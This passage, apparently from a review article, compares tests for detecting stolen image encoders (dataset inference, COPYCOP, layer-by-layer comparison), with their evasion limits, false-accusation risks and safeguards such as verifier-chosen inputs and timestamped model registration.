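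A thief who knows the method can train the stolen encoder to lower its similarity score. In the researchers' simulation, this brought the score close to −1 on the thief's own prompts, but the score stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret prompts. The owner therefore has to keep those prompts private.

The 672 unrelated pairs are limited evidence that false accusations are rare, because they come from only seven groups of models, and any one victim was compared with six unrelated groups. If each group counts once, the false-accusation rate could be as high as 39%. It could be at most about 0.4% if all 672 pairs were independent.

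The method also addresses a different kind of theft. Tang and colleagues assume that the thief has obtained the model's weights and altered them, whereas someone who steals an encoder through its interface trains a new network. That network can match the victim's final vectors without its layers computing them in the same steps, so the method could wrongly classify the copy as unrelated.

### How the three tests could accuse wrongly

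| Test | Access to the suspect | Changes it tolerated | Likely cause of a false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference for encoders | Vectors for the private training images and for unseen images | Reordering, added zeros, scaling, ten passes of further training | Lawful training on the same data |
| COPYCOP | Vectors for inputs that the owner designs | Rotation, wider output, removal of up to 40% of weights, fine-tuning | Shared checkpoint, or training that makes encoders ignore the same changes |
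| Layer-by-layer test | Vectors at every layer | Extensive further training, removal of parts, lower precision, merging | Shared checkpoint |

Dataset inference needs only output vectors, but it can require many private images. For the ImageNet victim, it used 200,000, and an owner who sent these through a rival's interface would be giving the rival the data. Dziedzic and colleagues avoid this by assuming that an arbitrator, such as a law-enforcement body, has full access to both encoders.

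COPYCOP and dataset inference can produce false accusations for different reasons, so each can be used to check the other. Suppose the victim and an innocent suspect both began as the same public encoder, and the owner then trained the victim on private images. COPYCOP might flag the suspect, since it still detected a copy after fine-tuning, and two lawful descendants of one encoder may keep the same flat inputs. Dataset inference should not flag the suspect, because it never learned from the private images. Dataset inference might instead flag an honest competitor that shares the victim's data but not its checkpoint, while COPYCOP should not. Agreement between the two tests would therefore be stronger evidence than either result alone, although many real copies would escape detection by at least one of them.

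All of this assumes that the owner is honest. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, show that an accuser who may choose the test inputs can often find some that make independent models look stolen. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar attacks on three ownership tests, with misleading inputs constructed by a simple, well-known method. In GrOVe, the verifier chooses the inputs, not the owner. COPYCOP would need the same safeguard, with the verifier running the search for flat inputs.

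C is also the same whichever encoder is called the victim, so a thief could accuse the owner. Waheed and colleagues therefore require developers to register a timestamped cryptographic record of each model before releasing it, and the verifier rejects any claim against a model registered before the accuser's.
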